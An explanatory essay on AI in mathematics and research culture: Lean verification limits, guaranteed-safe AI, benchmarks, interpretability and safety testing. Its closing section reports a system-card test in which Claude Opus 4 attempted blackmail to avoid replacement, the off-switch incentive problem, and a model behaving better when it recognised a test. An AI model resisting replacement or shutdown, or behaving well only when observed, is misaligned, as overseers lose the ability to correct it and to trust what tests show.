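A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the most edges needed to get from one corner to any other by the shortest route. For a cube this is three. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that the diameter is never more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only about 5 per cent above Hirsch's limit. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was the weaker claim that the diameter never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and the number of dimensions.

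The question matters for the simplex method, a standard way to find the best allocation of limited resources. The method moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope, so if even the shortest route is extremely long, no rule for choosing edges can make the method fast.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online project in 2010 to prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. OpenAI published a disproof by an internal model on 24 November 2026, showing that for any polynomial, some polytope has a larger diameter. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the smallest example in the construction has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, and that practical simplex programs use tricks that avoid the problem.

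Huiberts had not looked at the disproof but believed the result because Lean had checked it. That seems sensible here, since stating the conjecture takes only a few standard definitions.

### What a checker cannot settle

A correct Lean proof can be a proof of the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

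$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3: \quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

This is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If somebody typed $n < 0$ instead of $n \ge 3$, no natural number would meet the condition, so Lean would accept a very short proof.

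An expert can check a one-line statement quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and one blogger had not met anybody who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Lean accepted the proof, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

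In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything. It warned in its notes, quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some results without a formal proof "could have issues". It has since retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

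Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof can be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to turn a faulty proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, but it factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so the theorem passed although the original argument was wrong.

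Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. To bound the solution of one auxiliary equation, the paper uses four extra derivatives of the input, while the Lean code uses five and a different argument. They claim only that Lean has not checked the paper's argument, not that the paper is wrong. Formalisers sometimes change a proof on purpose, as the *Noperthedron* project did to avoid difficult trigonometry. Such differences do not affect whether the theorem is true, but they matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper.

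The checker can also have bugs. In 2026, Lean had one in its kernel, the small core program that makes the final check. Such bugs are rare, and misreading the statement is probably the larger risk.

### Proving that an AI system is safe

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed using proofs to guarantee that AI systems are safe. Their paper, "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", calls for a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least that the chance of failure is below some limit.

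Suppose a neural network controls the gates of a dam, and the water must never rise above 10 metres. In the world model, rain raises the water by at most 0.5 metres an hour, and fully open gates lower it by 0.8. Engineers add a program that checks the level every hour and opens the gates fully whenever it is above 9 metres, whatever the network outputs. If the level is 9 metres or less, it can reach at most 9.5 before the next check. If it is between 9 and 9.5, the open gates lower it by at least 0.3 over the next hour. The water therefore never rises above 9.5 metres, and the proof does not depend on how the network works.

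This avoids the objection that nobody can prove much about a network with billions of weights. Even for small networks of rectified units, deciding whether any input in a given range produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. But the proof still covers only a model of the dam. If a storm brings two metres of water in an hour or a tree jams the gates, the dam overflows even though the proof is valid. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the physical and biological systems behind the worst AI risks are too complex to model accurately enough for such proofs.

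Writing the specification is also difficult. "Below 10 metres" is easy to write down, but nobody has a formal definition of harm that would cover what a general-purpose assistant might do. Since 2024 AI has made proofs much easier to write, but people still have to judge whether the world model and the specification are right. The approach therefore looks promising for software and for machines with a few measurable quantities, but much less so for an assistant that takes any request.

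### Two readings of the revival

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, argued in 2025 that the success of models that use symbolic tools vindicated combining the two approaches. The evidence from mathematics partly supports him. Newell and Simon defined a problem as a generator of candidates and a test for solutions, which describes AlphaProof fairly well. AlphaProof also learned from Lean's mathematical library, a large store of explicit knowledge that volunteers had mostly written by hand. Cyc had tried to build a similar store of everyday knowledge. Mathematics suits this approach better because its terms have exact definitions and Lean rejects any entry whose proof does not work.

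The other reading, that learned models find the answers and logic is one of their tools, fits the recent results better. OpenAI's and Google's 2025 Olympiad models reached the same score as Harmonic's without writing in Lean, and OpenAI's agents had their Navier–Stokes proof before the formalisation began. Early symbolic AI depended on people writing down how to find an answer, and the field has not gone back to that.

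In *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025), Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon, describes the rise of neural networks as an "existential threat" to researchers like him and the interest in AI for mathematics as a relief, "at least for now". He argues that people will still need mathematics to say what they want from AI and to check what they get. For example, a town that asks an AI system to design a bridge will want calculations that its engineers can audit. Sun argues similarly and expects symbols to become mainly an interface between people and machines. In his example, pedestrians still need traffic lights even if self-driving cars do not. AlphaProof only partly fits this prediction, because Lean's verdicts were used to train it as well as to guarantee to people that its proofs are correct.

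Both readings apply mainly to mathematics and software, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. Most everyday reasoning, such as working out how Drew McDermott's soda cup became empty, has no such test.

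## How research itself changed

Most tasks have no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically, so researchers judge a program by its score on examples it has not seen. DARPA's speech tests of the late 1980s made shared tests, now called benchmarks, the normal way to compare systems. The spread of benchmarks changed what researchers publish and later gave a large advantage to organisations that could afford the biggest models.

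### Scores as results

A benchmark adds a public ranking to the shared data and fixed score of those tests, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses 45 interviews, archives and publication counts to trace how benchmarks spread. Other fields, such as information retrieval and computer vision, copied the speech researchers, and conferences began to run competitions without DARPA. David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anybody to use, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Over time, a top score became nearly a requirement for publishing at the main machine learning conferences.

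Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, wanted papers to include theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Many papers also plotted a learning curve, which shows how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, as Banko and Brill did for the task of choosing between "then" and "than". Methods that learned from few examples looked good on these plots. Tables of final scores have largely replaced them, and in a table a method gets no credit for learning from less data.

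A small difference between two scores may not show that one method is better. If a program is right 90 per cent of the time and the test has 2,000 examples, chance typically moves its score by about 0.7 percentage points, so a lead of half a point is weak evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper against judging research by rankings, cites evidence that the choice of test set often decides which method scores highest, and that a different random start can change a score by more than a reported gain.

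Using the same test for years also creates a problem, because people who keep adjusting their programs to raise a score end up fitting the test. Statisticians therefore advise locking test data away, but machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", since they should have failed and didn't. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of ImageNet test pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Programs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, so the published scores were too high, but the programs' ranking hardly changed.

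### One dominant method

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking helped turn AI into a "monoculture", a word for farmland with a single crop. They searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for five approaches to AI. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, the year after AlexNet. The number on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

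Their explanation is partly about careers. If a paper needs a top score, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the best existing system. Someone who starts from a different method has to close the whole gap with that system before anyone will publish the work.

Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because for 25 years researchers used them while pursuing many different methods. Decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks were each popular for a time, and all scored reasonably well. Koch and Peterson accept this, and in their account the other approaches faded only when graphics processors and large datasets arrived and helped neural networks far more.

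Benchmarks also gave deep learning a chance when it was unpopular. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls "a lot of stigma" around it. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning without striking results on a test that everyone understood. His account seems right for 2012. Koch and Peterson describe the risk that the next unpopular method may need a billion-dollar training run before it can compete.

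In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won an award for a ten-year-old paper on training support vector machines efficiently. In their speech they said that reviewers in 2007 had held them to strict mathematical standards, and they compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun replied angrily that refusing to use a method because nobody has a theory of it is like looking for your car keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else.

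In his reply, LeCun defends using the methods but doesn't dispute the lack of theory. François Chollet, who created a popular tool for building neural networks, told Koch and Peterson that the field was doing engineering, not science. Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, also says AI has advanced mostly through trial and error guided by performance. A later paper by Koch and Peterson, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that using large networks and judging them by their scores reinforced each other. Large networks are hard to explain, so reviewers had little besides the score to judge them by, and large networks were best at getting high scores.

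### From universities to companies

Communications of the ACM contrasts twentieth-century AI, which was mostly academic and government-funded, with today's field, which is mostly commercial and investor-funded. According to Koch and Peterson, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta alone spent at least $20 billion. Kenneth Church told them that "NIST no longer matters", referring to the US standards agency that had run many of the government's tests.

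In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the shift of AI research towards industry. About 21 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and almost 70 per cent in 2020. Companies built 11 per cent of the largest models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. Stanford's AI Index, which counts "notable" models and not only the largest, put the companies' share at 60 per cent in 2023 and nearly 90 per cent in 2024. Universities still produced more of the most cited papers.

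The cost of training explains much of this, and it probably affects which questions people study. In 2020, Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed the topics of AI papers on a large preprint site. They found that the variety of topics had stopped growing, and that papers involving companies were less varied than purely academic ones but had more influence. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing, and did less work on other methods, the social effects of AI, and uses in fields such as health.

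These figures predate ChatGPT, and narrowing is not necessarily a mistake, since people also stop working on methods when something better comes along. An anonymous scientist at Apple gave Koch and Peterson a less flattering reason, calling adding data and computing "the path of least resistance" because some improvement is guaranteed, whereas nobody can predict when a new idea will come.

Companies also have some control over how the public sees the results. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that developers highlight when they release models. Many are presented as tests of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics. The paper concludes that the benchmarks work more as marketing than as measurement.

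### Chomsky and Norvig

At a symposium for MIT's 150th birthday in 2011, Noam Chomsky criticised how researchers doing statistical work on language judged success. He said they defined it as "approximating unanalyzed data", which he thought was new in the history of science. He believed a model that predicts what people say could be useful without explaining anything about language.

In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, a long reply to Chomsky, Norvig wrote that he had spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he switched to probability. He saw colleagues make the same switch and none go the other way. He argued that a theory of understanding language needs probabilities because listeners have to work out what a speaker probably meant from noisy and ambiguous sound.

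One of his examples is the spelling rule "I before E except after C", which is easy to remember and feels like an explanation. In a trillion words of English, "I before E" alone is right about 79 per cent of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers that to 75 per cent, because words such as "science" and "society" make CIE nearly three times as common as CEI.

Norvig also compared two ways to count the handshakes when $n$ Supreme Court justices all shake hands with one another. One is the formula $n(n-1)/2$, and the other is a table with ten entries, from 0 handshakes for no justices to 36 for nine. Both give the same answers for the present court, so he said that any preference between them rests on something other than accuracy. But he acknowledged that if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45 and the table would have no entry. This ability to handle new cases is a large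 part of what Chomsky meant by insight. A language model does much better on new cases than a table does, but its users can't see its formula or where it will stop working.

Norvig's evidence that science has always valued accurate description is weaker. He looked through recent issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes and judged that all of them were more about modelling the world accurately than about insight, though he warned that he might be biased. The one abstract he quotes in full, about electrodes for light-emitting devices, reports measurements but relies on a theory of why such devices work.

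Other sciences have since moved towards prediction. *From inference to prediction* (2026) compares growth in mentions of different techniques with the growth of each discipline. Since 2015, mentions of deep learning have grown faster than every broad area of science. Mentions of linear and logistic regression, whose few parameters researchers can interpret one by one, have stagnated or grown more slowly than the disciplines that use these methods.

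### What students no longer learn

Few students now learn Chomsky's side of the debate. In "A Pendulum Swung Too Far", Church complained that textbooks had dropped the critics his generation had defeated, especially Chomsky, Minsky and John Pierce. He wanted courses to teach their arguments because they described real limits. For example, Minsky and Papert's theorems about weighted sums also apply to logistic regression and to the simple methods that many programs used to sort documents. Church expected the next generation to have to tackle the harder patterns that short word sequences can't capture.

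Church also forecast that researchers would return to methods based on rules and reasoning in the 2010s. Ten years later, Church and Liberman admitted that the rebellion he expected had taken "an unexpected turn", because young researchers had adopted neural networks instead. Church was right that the harder patterns in language mattered, but transformers learned many of them from text. Teachers did not follow his advice. Church and Liberman reported that courses were dropping older topics to make room for current methods, even though the paper on BERT, a popular transformer, was only about two years old.

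### The mathematicians' declaration

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration that made a complaint similar to Chomsky's. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, posted by Tao (2026), calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be a good test because solving it took new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. AI companies can now produce the solution without the rest of this process. The signatories worry that rushed announcements of solutions leave no time to identify the new ideas or credit earlier work, and that students will lose the problems they used to learn on.

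*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week. It also includes an objection from Google DeepMind mathematician Nguyen, who agrees that understanding is the point of mathematics but argues that the meaning of understanding keeps changing. He sees nothing new in a community having to work out what a proof means, since no one person can fully absorb the proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

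In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects on behalf of mathematicians who enjoy solving problems and treat understanding as a means to that. He sees a spectrum of attitudes and doesn't want to call one end wrong. He does agree that mathematics faces a crisis, which has affected his own work. His group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models now prove interesting theorems without that insight into human reasoning, which removed one of the group's main reasons for the work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had also hoped to learn about human thinking from their programs. Gowers still thinks it is valuable to understand how people prove theorems, but building a prover no longer requires it.

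Cohn (2026) gives a practical reason to value understanding in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*. People who lack understanding can't work out which question they need answered, so a supply of correct answers is less useful than it sounds. This is a better argument than an appeal to curiosity because it also applies to engineers and companies.

### Reading the weights

MYCIN could show a doctor the rule it was using, but a neural network has no such rules. Norvig agreed that a person can't understand a model by inspecting billions of parameters one at a time, and suggested studying where it succeeds and fails. But engineers also want to fix the failures. Church and Liberman quote a team that found that text-to-speech networks make embarrassing errors, which are hard to fix when a single network does the whole job. By 2020 three major conferences had tutorials on interpretability,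 the study of how trained networks work inside.

One difficulty is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list of unit outputs $x$ as a sum of patterns:

$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Each $d$ is a fixed pattern across many units, and each $f$ measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training keeps almost all the $f$'s at zero for any one piece of text, which tends to produce patterns that a person can name. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million patterns from one of its Claude models. One was active for text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held its strength at ten times the normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, which showed that the pattern affected what the model wrote.

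In 2025 another Anthropic team traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One set of patterns estimated the size of the answer, while another determined from 6 + 9 that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible but did not describe the model's own calculation. The team's tracing method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

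### Safety: from stated goals to tested behaviour

Research on making advanced AI safe began closer to the logicists' approach. In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published a research agenda for aligning superintelligent machines with human interests. Before anyone built such a machine, they wanted a mathematical theory of how it should reason and what goals it should have. They pointed out that Claude Shannon had described in 1950 how a computer with unlimited speed could play perfect chess, decades before real machines played well.

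An off button shows why this is hard. A machine that scores 10 points for finishing a job and 0 for being switched off does best by blocking the button. If its designers award 12 points for being switched off, it does best by getting somebody to press the button. If they make the two outcomes worth the same, the machine has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to repair the button if a wire breaks. Soares, Fallenstein and two colleagues analysed schemes of this kind and found none satisfactory. In 2020 MIRI said that its main line of research had largely failed, and in 2024 it turned mostly to policy and public communication.

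Meanwhile other researchers had stopped trying to write goals down. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one. A network learned to give each clip a score, $r$, so that the chance of the person preferring clip A to clip B was

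$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person will choose A is 73 per cent. When the person chooses A, training moves the two scores further apart. A robot then learned by reinforcement to earn high scores, which required only about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time. In 2022 OpenAI applied the same idea to language models. People preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

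The goal of such a model is spread across its weights, so developers have to test what it has learned, and they publish the results in system cards. In one test from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. It read in emails that the company was about to replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The test left the model little choice but to accept being replaced or blackmail the engineer. It attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. Anthropic also reported that when the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as writing to senior staff to plead its case.

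A test like this can find a problem that nobody thought to rule out in advance, which is an advantage over a theory of ideal machines. But it is reliable only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025, about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit included a remark by the model that it might be in a test. The researchers then used interpretability methods to suppress the internal patterns linked to recognising tests. In some cases the model misbehaved more often, so part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising that it was being tested.
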